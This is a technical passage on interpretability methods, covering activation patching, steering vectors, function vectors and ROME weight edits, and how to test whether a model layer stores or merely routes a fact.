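The first check is to reuse the patch on other facts. Suppose an experimenter finds a vector that makes a model answer "Paris" to a question about the Eiffel Tower that it had got wrong. The experimenter can insert the same vector into questions the model gets wrong about the Colosseum and Big Ben, and then into questions about a different relation. If the answers are "Rome" and "London", the vector doesn't contain the city, but if they are all "Paris", it probably does. Success on other facts doesn't prove routing, because a vector that merely makes common words less likely could also correct many answers.

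For an attention head, the experimenter should patch the pattern, the values and the whole output separately. The prompts need different items at the position the head attends to in the source run, as with D and E in the letter task. The controls are other heads in the same layers, and patterns from the wrong layer or loop. An MLP neuron has no attention pattern, but the experimenter can check whether patching it changes the patterns of later heads, and whether the patch's effect disappears when those patterns are held fixed.

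The remaining check is to disable the supposed store and the supposed access signal separately, then try to rescue the answer. The rescue is necessary because both lesions can reduce recall to almost nothing, as in the models with a router. The access signal for the rescue should come from an undamaged run about a different fact, so that it can't bring the answer with it:

| What the experimenter disables | Answer before the rescue | Answer after inserting the access signal |
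|---|---|---|
| Access signal | Wrong | Right |
| Stored fact | Wrong | Still wrong |

If the answer returns after the access lesion but not after the content lesion, the experimenter has good evidence that access and content are separate. If it returns after both, the model probably has another copy of the fact or the content lesion missed part of the store. If it returns after neither, the access lesion may have damaged the content too, or the inserted signal may have arrived too late for the layers that use it, so the experimenter should repeat the rescue at earlier layers.

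## Checking what later layers do with the edited value

Changing a value inside a model can produce the same output as pushing the model towards an answer. Suppose a model is keeping a running total, which is now 7, and must double it next. Changing the total to 8 makes the model answer 16, but so does only raising the score of "16". If the model must add 1 instead, the first edit makes it answer 9, while the second still favours 16. An experimenter therefore has to check what the model computes from an activation before claiming that the activation holds a value.

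### A task in which the order of moves matters

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve ran this kind of test on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They fine-tuned it to read a starting state and a list of moves, then write the new state after each move.

Each state consists of a cell in a two-by-two grid and a bit, 0 or 1. The cell depends only on which moves the model has applied, while the bit also depends on their order. For example, Q then T leads to the same cell as T then Q, but to a different bit. The researchers call it the hidden bit, although the model writes it as a letter after every move. They used two sets of rules, Q8 and D8, which differ only in how moves update this bit. For example, two T moves in a row flip it under Q8 but not under D8.

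The researchers gave the model a correct record of the states so far and edited the residual stream before layer 12, at the letter for the current hidden bit:

edited = original + projection of (average for the opposite bit − average for the current bit)

Both averages are for the same grid cell, and the projection keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, so this is a rank-16 edit. The letter in the text stays the same, so the text and the edited activation give different values.

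If the model computes from the edited value, its next bit should be the result of applying the next move to the edited state. This happened in 80% of cases under Q8 and 91% under D8. Edits of the same rank in random subspaces, or perpendicular to the chosen subspace, had this effect in only about 2% of cases, so the answer does not change under just any disturbance at this token. Replacing the whole vector worked no better than the rank-16 edit. In a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, the rank-16 edit worked in 93% and 94% of cases.

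### Changing the next move

These figures could still arise if the edit favoured a particular letter. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move to one that should produce the other bit. An edit that favoured one letter would give the same answer after both moves. The share of answers that fitted the actual move exceeded the share that fitted the alternative by 0.57 under Q8 and 0.68 under D8. Since only two answers were possible, the answers fitted the actual move about 79 per cent of the time under Q8 and 84 per cent under D8.

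The edited activation might also have contained the next state already, because the prompt lists all the moves before the model starts writing and the model could have computed it in advance. To test this, the researchers inserted an activation from a real run that was in the opposite state and whose own next move led to a different bit. If the activation carried the source run's next bit, the model should have repeated that bit. Instead, it followed the move in the base prompt in 80 per cent of cases under Q8 and 90 per cent under D8, which rules out copying as the main explanation.

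However, a model could also pass all of these tests by computing the next bit from the original state and then reversing it. Under both sets of rules, flipping the hidden bit before a move always flips it after the move as well, so this model would give the same answers as one that computes from the edited state. A reset move, which sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, would distinguish the two. After a reset, the model that computes from the edited state would still give 0, while the one that reverses its result would give 1.

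The edit also worked when the model wrote its own record of the states, though less reliably under Q8. The next bit followed the edited state in 90 per cent of cases under D8 and 66 per cent under Q8, below the 70 per cent threshold the researchers had set for Q8 in advance. Under D8, about 86 per cent of the following states also fitted the edit, but they add little evidence because the model could read the first changed state from its own text.

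### A compact value without a compact mechanism

The edit needed only one dimension out of 3,584 under Q8 and two under D8, fewer than the 16 used. To find out how the value reached the next answer, Shih and colleagues disabled 38 candidate components one at a time. Most were attention links, meaning attention from one token position to another in a single layer.

Under Q8, one link in layer 22 carried 94 per cent of the effect. It runs from the current hidden bit to the position where the model predicts the next one. No other candidate carried more than 15 per cent. Blocking a comparable link from the grid cell had almost no effect, and the result held in a second sample of prompts.

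Under D8, the same link was the most important but carried only 24 per cent. Blocking a fixed set of four links removed 68.7 per cent on average across ten samples, two of which the researchers had used to choose the set. On the other eight, blocking all four together removed more than the sum of blocking each one separately. A value that fits in two dimensions can therefore depend on a mechanism spread over several layers, so finding a small subspace doesn't show that the computation happens in one place.

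The 94 per cent needs careful reading. The researchers measured the effect as a difference between two shares:

selectivity = share of answers that fit the edited state − share that fit the original state

Blocking the link reduced selectivity from 0.595 to 0.035, which means that about 52 per cent of answers fit the edited state and 48 per cent the original. If blocking the link had undone the edit, selectivity would have fallen well below zero, since the random edits have an agreement of 0.02 and so a selectivity of about −0.96. The link accounts for nearly all of the model's bias towards the edited state, but blocking it did not return the model to the original state.

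### Function vectors

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. One widely used kind comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). The method uses prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as pairs of English and Spanish words. It finds the attention heads that contribute most to conveying the task, averages each head's output over many such prompts, and sums the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model perform the task.

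Shih and colleagues first built function vectors for the hidden bit under Q8. These vectors produced the intended next bit in 64 per cent of new cases, not far below the rank-16 edit's 80 per cent. But their change was about 2.2 times as long as the rank-16 edit and pointed in a rather different direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.254.

This doesn't show that the function vectors worked in a different way. Multiplying 2.2 by 0.254 gives 0.56, so a typical function vector still moved the activation more than half as far along the rank-16 edit's direction as the edit itself did. That movement could account for some of the function vectors' success. A direct test would remove the component along that direction and check whether the rest of the vector still changed the answer.

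The researchers then turned to two ordinary tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each correct prompt had ten examples with the right answers, and a shuffled version paired the same words wrongly. All the interventions started from the shuffled prompt and changed the final token's vector. The score compares how much each one raised the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative answer:

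effect = average gain from the intervention ÷ average gain from the reference patch

The reference patch replaced the final token's vector with its value from the correct prompt after the chosen layer and again after every later layer. It produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model, which is close to guaranteed because the model computes its answer from the vector inserted by the last replacement.

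| Change after one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

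Patching the natural activation at one layer gave less than 2 per cent of the reference effect, while the function vectors gave 54 and 82 per cent. But the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median difference between the correct and shuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama.

### The natural-size test

If a function vector recreates the activation that the model normally has when it performs the task, it should also work at the size of the normal difference. For each prompt, the researchers therefore rescaled the function vector v:

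natural-size vector = v × (length of correct − shuffled activation) ÷ (length of v)

This almost eliminated the effect in both models. A function vector can therefore succeed without restoring the activation the model would have had at that layer.

The comparison vectors suggest that the two models respond for different reasons. In Qwen, the effect was roughly proportional to size, since 0.544 divided by 77 is 0.007. The natural change also worked when the researchers enlarged it, but so did the other task's function vector. Qwen therefore responds to several large, structured changes at this layer, so the vector's success is weak evidence that it specifies the past tense. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked, which makes a general disturbance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that later layers treat the vector as a value. The tasks and layers also differed, so this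 may not be a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

The natural patch may have failed for a reason unrelated to steering. All the attention heads used to build the function vectors are in later layers than the ones where the researchers added those vectors. In a normal run, these heads have not yet produced any output when the model reaches the tested layer, so patching in the correct activation there may fail because it can't contain that output. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model may represent the task at another layer or position, or across several activations. Running both tests at a layer after the selected heads would be more informative.

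They also checked whether the model converts the vector into a lasting representation of the task. They added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If other activations had taken over its role by then, the answer should have stayed changed after the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect until late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The models apparently depended on the added vector itself for most of the forward pass.

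### When activations leave their normal range

A vector 77 times the usual difference is an extreme case, but ordinary patches can also produce activations that never occur in normal runs. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that the only convex regions that avoid this problem are boxes whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

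They also measured divergence from natural activations in language models for three methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and patching with a version of DAS. For all three, the changed activations were further from a sample of natural activations than a second natural sample was. This shows that divergence is common, but not that it invalidates the results.

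Divergence can be harmless even outside a null space. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 5 to 2 doesn't affect the network's output, though it may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Divergence can be harmful if it activates an unused path, as with dormant directions, or if its effect appears only in some contexts.

Grant and colleagues illustrate the second danger with a small network that chooses between classes A, B and C and also receives a context signal. A patch meant to change an input's class from B to A works when the signal is 0.5. When the signal is 1, however, the patched network chooses C, which the unpatched network never does unless the signal exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only the first context would call the patch a success. Testing an edit in several contexts can therefore reveal side effects, as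 well as help show whether later layers compute with the edited value or the edit simply pushes the output toward a particular answer.

Their proposed remedy is to add a penalty to the DAS loss. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the combination of values the patch should create. The search then favours subspaces whose patched activations lie close to this average:

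total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance from the natural average

In an experiment with a Llama-based model, a small ε reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty without the DAS loss reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes that the search had not used.

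The penalty applies to all divergence, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden paths stay inactive. This is a serious limitation because, in Liu and Chen's planted-path tests, interventions that succeeded through the wrong path often looked more natural than genuine successes.

In those tests, Liu and Chen also tried penalising unusual activity in later MLP layers instead. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2 Small, when the planted paths pushed individual neurons out of range, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on those paths from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. But the penalty can steer a search towards a natural mechanism only if the search has access to one. When they barred DAS from the directions that genuinely carried the signal,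 at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still relied on planted paths.

### What a state test leaves out

The hidden-bit experiment is good evidence that a model can compute from an edited value, but it differs from most experiments on facts in two ways. First, the researchers had trained the model to write every state. The original Qwen model, and a version trained only on final answers, stayed at chance on the same test. In all three models, a probe could read the current bit perfectly at the edited token, because the bit was the letter written there. Second, the edit closely resembled replacing that letter, whereas a prompt about the Eiffel Tower usually contains no word that states its country.

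The bit represents a state rather than a stored fact. Editing it tests whether the model applies its update rules to the new value, but doesn't show which weights contain those rules.

*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of changing the next move to many kinds of operation. The researchers save an activation before choosing what the model must do next, then compare activations by how the model responds to operations such as querying, comparing, inverting and updating. Two activations that give the same answer now may lead to different answers later. The researchers also hold out some operations from the search, so a representation that works only for the operations used in the search should fail on the others. An experiment on facts can use the same principle by asking for several consequences of an edited attribute.

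### An equivalent test for a fact

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) carried out a simple version of this check on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They then suppressed the internal features that represented Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento", the capital of California.

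The prompt about Oakland also asked for a capital, so its answer was also Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues had identified separate features for California and for saying "Sacramento", which makes it less likely that the edit copied the answer. A source prompt that asked a different question about California would guard against copying better, as the conflicting continuation does in the hidden-bit task.

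For the Eiffel Tower, an experimenter could try to change the country from France to Japan. The source prompt might ask for the currency of the country where Himeji Castle stands, so that its own answer is "yen". The castle is in the city of Himeji, which helps to separate its country from its identity. After patching, the base prompt asks for the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country, that country's main language, or the city where the tower stands:

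| What the patch does | Capital | Language | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | Paris | French | Paris |
| Changes the country | Tokyo | Japanese | Paris |
| Inserts the castle's identity | Tokyo | Japanese | Himeji |
| Pushes towards the source's answer | yen | yen | yen |
| Pushes towards the word "Japan" | Japan | Japan | Japan |

The patched activation might also contain Tokyo and Japanese as facts that the source run had already retrieved. To rule this out, the experimenter can test a consequence that the model could not have computed during the source run. The base prompt might say, "Sites in France have red tickets and sites in Japan have blue tickets. The ticket for the Eiffel Tower is". If the patch changes the country, the answer should change from red to blue. If the experimenter swaps the colours in the rule, the patched answer should become red. This swap is the closest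 equivalent of changing the next move, because the patch stays the same and only the rule changes. A patch that carried the castle's identity would produce the same colours, so the experimenter still needs the question about the city.

The model must first answer all of these questions correctly without a patch, and the experimenter should report how large the patch is compared with normal differences between landmarks. Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger interventions for some replacements that were not US states, and suggest that these fitted less naturally into the model's computation. The experimenter must also apply the patch after the model has retrieved the country but before it uses that information, so the test needs to try several layers.

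A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model might have gone directly from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" without using the country. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes another case in which a model seems to use the same fact in two ways. There, an intervention disrupts explicit report and flexible reasoning but leaves automatic language processing intact. The experimenter should therefore report results for each kind of question separately, since an average could hide a patch that works perfectly on one route and not at all on another.

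If the capital, language and ticket colour all change as predicted and the city does not, later layers very probably use the patched activation as the landmark's country during that run.

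## Comparing activation results with edits to the weights

Patching activations to change a landmark's country affects the model's answer only for that run. The fact has to be in the weights, so one way to test whether a located site stores it is to edit the weights there and see whether the model gives a new answer from then on. Such edits usually work, but they also work in layers where tracing shows no sign of the fact.

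### How a rank-one edit works

Meng and colleagues designed an edit of this kind to follow up their causal tracing. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only W, the down-projection of one MLP layer. They treat W as a memory that turns keys into values. A key is the layer's expanded activation at the subject's last token, and a value is the output that W computes from it. (Attention has its own keys and values, which are unrelated.)

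Suppose an experimenter wants to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome:

1. To get the key k, the experimenter runs the model on "Eiffel Tower" after each of 50 short random texts and averages the expanded activations at "Tower".
2. To get the target value t, the experimenter uses gradient descent to find an output at "Tower" that makes the model answer "Rome". The loss also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower doesn't turn into something else.
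3. The experimenter changes W so that it turns k into t, while its outputs on ordinary text change as little as possible.

The last step is a least-squares problem with one constraint, W_new k = t. Its solution is

W_new = W + a bᵀ

a = t − Wk

b = C⁻¹k ÷ (k·C⁻¹k)

The matrix C records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse turns b away from the directions in which keys from ordinary text vary most. The edit adds the rank-one matrix abᵀ to W, so it adds (b·x)a to the layer's output for any activation x. Since b·k is 1, the output for the Eiffel Tower changes by a, from Wk to t.

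In the two-neuron layer used earlier, W = (0 1) maps the activation (2, 1) to 1. If ordinary keys vary equally in all directions, C drops out of the formula. For a target of 4, a is then 3, b is (0.4, 0.2) and the new matrix is (1.2 1.6), which gives 1.2 × 2 + 1.6 × 1 = 4. The activation (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to the key (2, 1), still gives 2. The edit makes the output depend on the first neuron, which had a weight of 0 in the original matrix.

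### The case for editing where tracing points

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one for almost every edited prompt and for 96.4 per cent of rewordings. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the true answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. For example, after they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still called Robert Millikan an astronomer, as it had before.

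Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and those at layer 18 generalised best to rewordings. Layer 18 is close to layer 15, where restoring the residual vector had its largest effect in causal tracing. They took this agreement as confirmation that the MLP layers found by tracing store the facts.

However, both peaks are averages over many facts. Middle layers might be convenient places to edit a fact whether or not they store it. If tracing locates storage, editing layer 20 should work better for a fact whose trace peaks there than for one whose trace peaks at layer 5.

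### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase and colleagues ran this comparison on 652 facts in GPT-J, editing each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before) ÷ (1 − P(new answer) before)

The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect explained almost no more. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores, with a correlation of −0.13. In most layers the correlation was close to zero.

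The 94.7 per cent may give an exaggerated impression. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation within the earlier layers for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects ROME's failure at layer 28.

The broader results make it unlikely that this ceiling explains everything. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods. MEMIT spreads a similar update over several layers, and the other two methods fine-tune one layer or five neighbouring layers, with a limit on how far each weight can move. They applied all four methods to five problems:

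- insert a false answer
- insert the answer that the model gave when noise hid the subject
- make the true answer less likely
- make the true answer more likely
- keep the noise on the subject and make the model give the true answer anyway.

Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fine-tuning on the last problem, which uses the same noisy input as causal tracing. Even there, always choosing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the trace to choose one.

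The main conclusion also held when they measured success on rewordings or similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL or a second set of facts, or located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. They suggest that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights can override it. In their view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so.

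This fits part of Meng and colleagues' original hypothesis, the conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. But if that is true, a successful edit at layer 17 can't show that the model was using layer 17 for this fact before the edit.

### Why an edit can work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact

Makelov and colleagues explain this by comparing rank-one edits with interventions on a single direction. A patch along v adds a multiple of Wv to the layer's output, and the multiple depends on the activation's projection onto v. A rank-one edit adds a multiple of a, which depends on the projection onto b. The two can therefore have similar effects if v is chosen well.

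Ordinary patches were too weak to match ROME, because v has length one while a and b can have any length. Makelov and colleagues therefore let v have any length too, and replaced the source activation with zero:

changed = x − (v·x) v

This is the formula for ablating one direction, but without the restriction on length. It adds −(v·x)Wv to the layer's output, where the edit adds (b·x)a. To make these similar, they chose

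v = αW⁺a + u

Here W⁺a is the shortest activation that W maps to a, α is a positive number, and u lies in the null space of W. Since W maps u to zero, changing u doesn't affect the direction that the intervention writes. It changes only what the intervention reads, so they could choose u to make v·x follow b·x as closely as possible, with the opposite sign.

In the two-neuron layer, a is 3 and W⁺a is (0, 3). With α = 1/3 and u = (−2, 0), v is (−2, 1). Its dot product with (2, 1) is −3, so the intervention adds 3v to (2, 1), which gives (−4, 4). Multiplying this by W gives 4, the same output as the edit produced.

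| Change to the layer | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Rank-one edit to W | (2, 1) | 4 |
| Intervention along v = (−2, 1) | (−4, 4) | 4 |
| Null-space part alone, (−2, 0) | (−6, 1) | 1 |
| Row-space part alone, (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 |

The intervention needs both parts. The null-space part reads the first neuron, which has no effect on the original matrix's output, and the row-space part writes the result in a direction that does affect that output.

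Makelov and colleagues calculated such interventions for ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35 of its 48 layers, the interventions closely matched the edits on all three measures: rewrite score, direction read, and total variance added to the layer's output. After the researchers removed the null-space part of v, every rewrite score was below 0.001.

They did not rescale the remaining part, so some of this drop could come from shortening v, as in the dispute over the three-unit network. But removing u leaves the written direction unchanged, so the intervention mainly lost its ability to detect the subject. This suggests that it had detected the subject mostly through directions that the original matrix maps to zero.

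An edit can therefore succeed even if the original matrix did not contain "Paris". It requires only that the layer's expanded activation distinguish the Eiffel Tower from other subjects, that the new matrix be able to write the target value, and that later layers respond to that value. The first condition is easy to meet because the MLP receives the subject's residual vector as input, and the second holds because the experimenter is free to change the matrix.

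The close match begins at layer 20, above layer 18, where Meng and colleagues' edits generalised best. It therefore explains how ROME can succeed beyond the site that tracing identifies, but it is weaker evidence of what the layers at that site originally contained. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check whether the interventions changed other facts that should follow from the edit.

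An edit to the weights is supposed to change the model, so the edit itself is not an illusion. But its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

### From a patch to an edit

The relationship also works in the other direction. Take any patch from a source activation into a base activation along a unit direction v. The following rank-one edit gives exactly the same layer output at the patched token:

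a = (v·source − v·base) Wv

b = any vector for which b·base = 1

For example, patching from (7, 1) into (2, 1) along (0.6, 0.8) raised the two-neuron layer's output from 1 to 3.4. Changing the matrix from (0 1) to (0.96 1.48) gives the same output without a patch, since 0.96 × 2 + 1.48 × 1 = 3.4.

Unlike the patch, the edit affects every token the model processes, so the final answer could still differ. Makelov and colleagues compared the two on 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations and found negligible differences.

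For the patches in this comparison, the researchers used DAS to train one direction in the MLP activations at the subject's last token for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along this direction often changed the first answer to the second, but patching only its row-space part did not. Replacing the whole MLP activation hardly affected the logits of the two answers. They had found the same pattern for name order in GPT-2 Small, but the effect was stronger here.

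### One direction for each pair of facts

Wu and colleagues object that researchers should not use DAS this way. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a test can support only the trivial hypothesis that the patched model returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues expect many directions to pass it but few to work on any other fact.

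The objection is convincing with respect to discovery. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair may carry no information that the model uses for other landmarks. The factual-recall patches therefore don't show that DAS would mislead a researcher who tested it on held-out facts. The experiment on name order is better evidence of that risk because it used new test prompts.

The overfitting objection is much weaker against the result about edits. The interventions that matched ROME were derived from the edits themselves through the formula for v, not from DAS. ROME is also designed to fit each update to one fact, so we shouldn't expect an edit about the Eiffel Tower to change where the model places the Colosseum. The relevant tests are whether the edit still works when the prompt is reworded and whether it leaves other facts unchanged. Overfitting could affect the comparison on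 40 pairs, since those patches did come from DAS, but the formula that converts a patch into an edit holds for any direction, including an overfitted one.

The two sides partly agree. If many directions can produce the right answer for a single pair, changing one fact at a chosen layer is weak evidence about that layer, whether the experimenter changes an activation or a weight.

### Optimised edits at random heads

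*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reaches a similar conclusion with attention heads. The experiment concerned truthfulness rather than individual facts, and used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

The researchers first trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then shifted each selected head's output along the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers. This improved the model's answers significantly more than the same kind of shift at 16 randomly chosen heads, a comparison that used 16 random selections. Many experimenters would have considered this enough to conclude that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

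But the comparison favoured the selected heads, because the probes and the shifts both relied on how well a head's activations separated true answers from false ones. Random heads might have needed a different kind of intervention. The researchers therefore tried to find the best intervention for each set of heads by training a rank-one update to those heads' weights to make the model favour true answers.

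The optimised edit worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as training the output matrices of all the heads. It often worked just as well at random heads. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and at five of them the edit matched the full training. None of the five had a high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would each be enough alone, though 24 heads are too few for a precise estimate.

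The selected heads kept a small advantage when the researchers measured the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have found something real. Truthfulness is also a general tendency, so interventions might be able to change it at more places in a model than they could change a single fact. The result shows how misleading a comparison can be when the experimenter optimises the intervention only at the favoured site, though it doesn't show that every head can control every fact.

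### How editors choose layers now

Editing tools in 2026 still offer tracing as a way to choose which layer to edit. Benz and colleagues include it in theirs, although their own tests showed how much the traced layer can shift when the wording changes. Other researchers skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at the default layer in EasyEdit, a widely used editing library. Such defaults may still depend on tracing indirectly. ROME's default layer for GPT-J, for instance, came from tracing results averaged over many facts.

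Using an average in this way is easier to defend than tracing each fact separately. Causal tracing highlighted the MLP layers and the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues' edits worked better at that token than at others. Hase and colleagues accept this as a useful contribution, though they note that nobody has tested the choice of token fact by fact. Some neuron-level work is also more favourable to localisation, because edits were more robust when the experimenter selected neurons that matter across several wordings of a question. In unlearning, however, restricting an update to the region known to hold the information doesn't always help.

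Benz and colleagues also describe a successful edit that does not look like a replacement of the old record. GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". When they decoded the residual stream after each layer, "South" became the top word at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the answer to "Germany", "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. Tracing had pointed to layer 7, where an edit had a similar effect. This is only one fact, and ROME optimises its target value to produce the new answer, which alone may make it appear early. Still, the new answer clearly did not follow the old one's path through the model.

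### What would be stronger evidence of storage

The first requirement is a fair comparison with other sites. The experimenter should update every layer with the same rank, size limit and amount of training, and compare the results for each fact. ROME succeeds at almost every layer, so its success rate may not distinguish the layers well. A more sensitive measure would be the size of the smallest update at each layer that changes the answer. If that size is consistently lowest at the layer that tracing identified for that fact, and not just in the middle of the model, then tracing has predicted something about the weights.

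The edit should also hold when the prompt is reworded, including when the subject is named differently. The rewordings in Meng and colleagues' dataset leave the subject's name unchanged, so they produce much the same key. A harder test is to ask about "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built", or to ask which famous tower stands in Rome. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when asked for a landmark in Seattle. Changing that answer takes a second edit.

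Another test is whether an edit carries over to the logical consequences of the new fact. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, and the people around it mostly speak Italian. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies in which edits often failed to carry over to related facts like these. Such a failure counts against the idea that the edit replaced a single record from which the model derives the related facts. It doesn't prove that the edit missed the record for the city, because the model may have learned separately that the tower is in France.

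The experimenter also has to check for damage elsewhere in the model. ROME protects other knowledge with the matrix C, which reflects only the text it was computed from. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Moir*) studied two later editors that use the same kind of matrix. After 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with one of them, the model's accuracy on a set of school maths problems was 10.9 per cent when C came from Wikipedia and 79.9 per cent when it came from text the model had generated. Edits can therefore leave neighbouring facts intact and still harm abilities that the usual tests don't cover.

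Even a single edit can seriously damage a model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose about fiftyfold. This happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because the denominator in the formula for b is then abnormal, which makes the update far too large. A corrected version of ROME avoids the problem.

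Resistance to relearning is a better test of whether an edit has removed a fact or only hidden it. Suppose an experimenter edits layer 17 until the model no longer answers "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, then briefly retrains the model on other landmarks, without mentioning the tower. If "Paris" returns, a usable record must have survived somewhere. If it doesn't, and the model needs as much training to relearn the answer as it needs to learn an unfamiliar fact, the edit probably removed the record. As a control, the experimenter makes the same edit at other layers. A quick return doesn't show that layer 17 held no copy, because models can have more than one route to a fact.

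All these tests depend on an update that the experimenter designed, which may create a new route to the answer. For a fact that the model learned during a known period of fine-tuning, a more direct test is to save the weights from before and after the training and put the old weights back one layer at a time, much as Sun and colleagues transferred weights between two versions of Llama. If the new fact disappears only when layer 17 is restored, then the changes that training made to layer 17 are necessary for recalling it. Those changes could affect access to the fact rather than its content, so the experimenter should also try to rescue the answer with an access signal from another fact.
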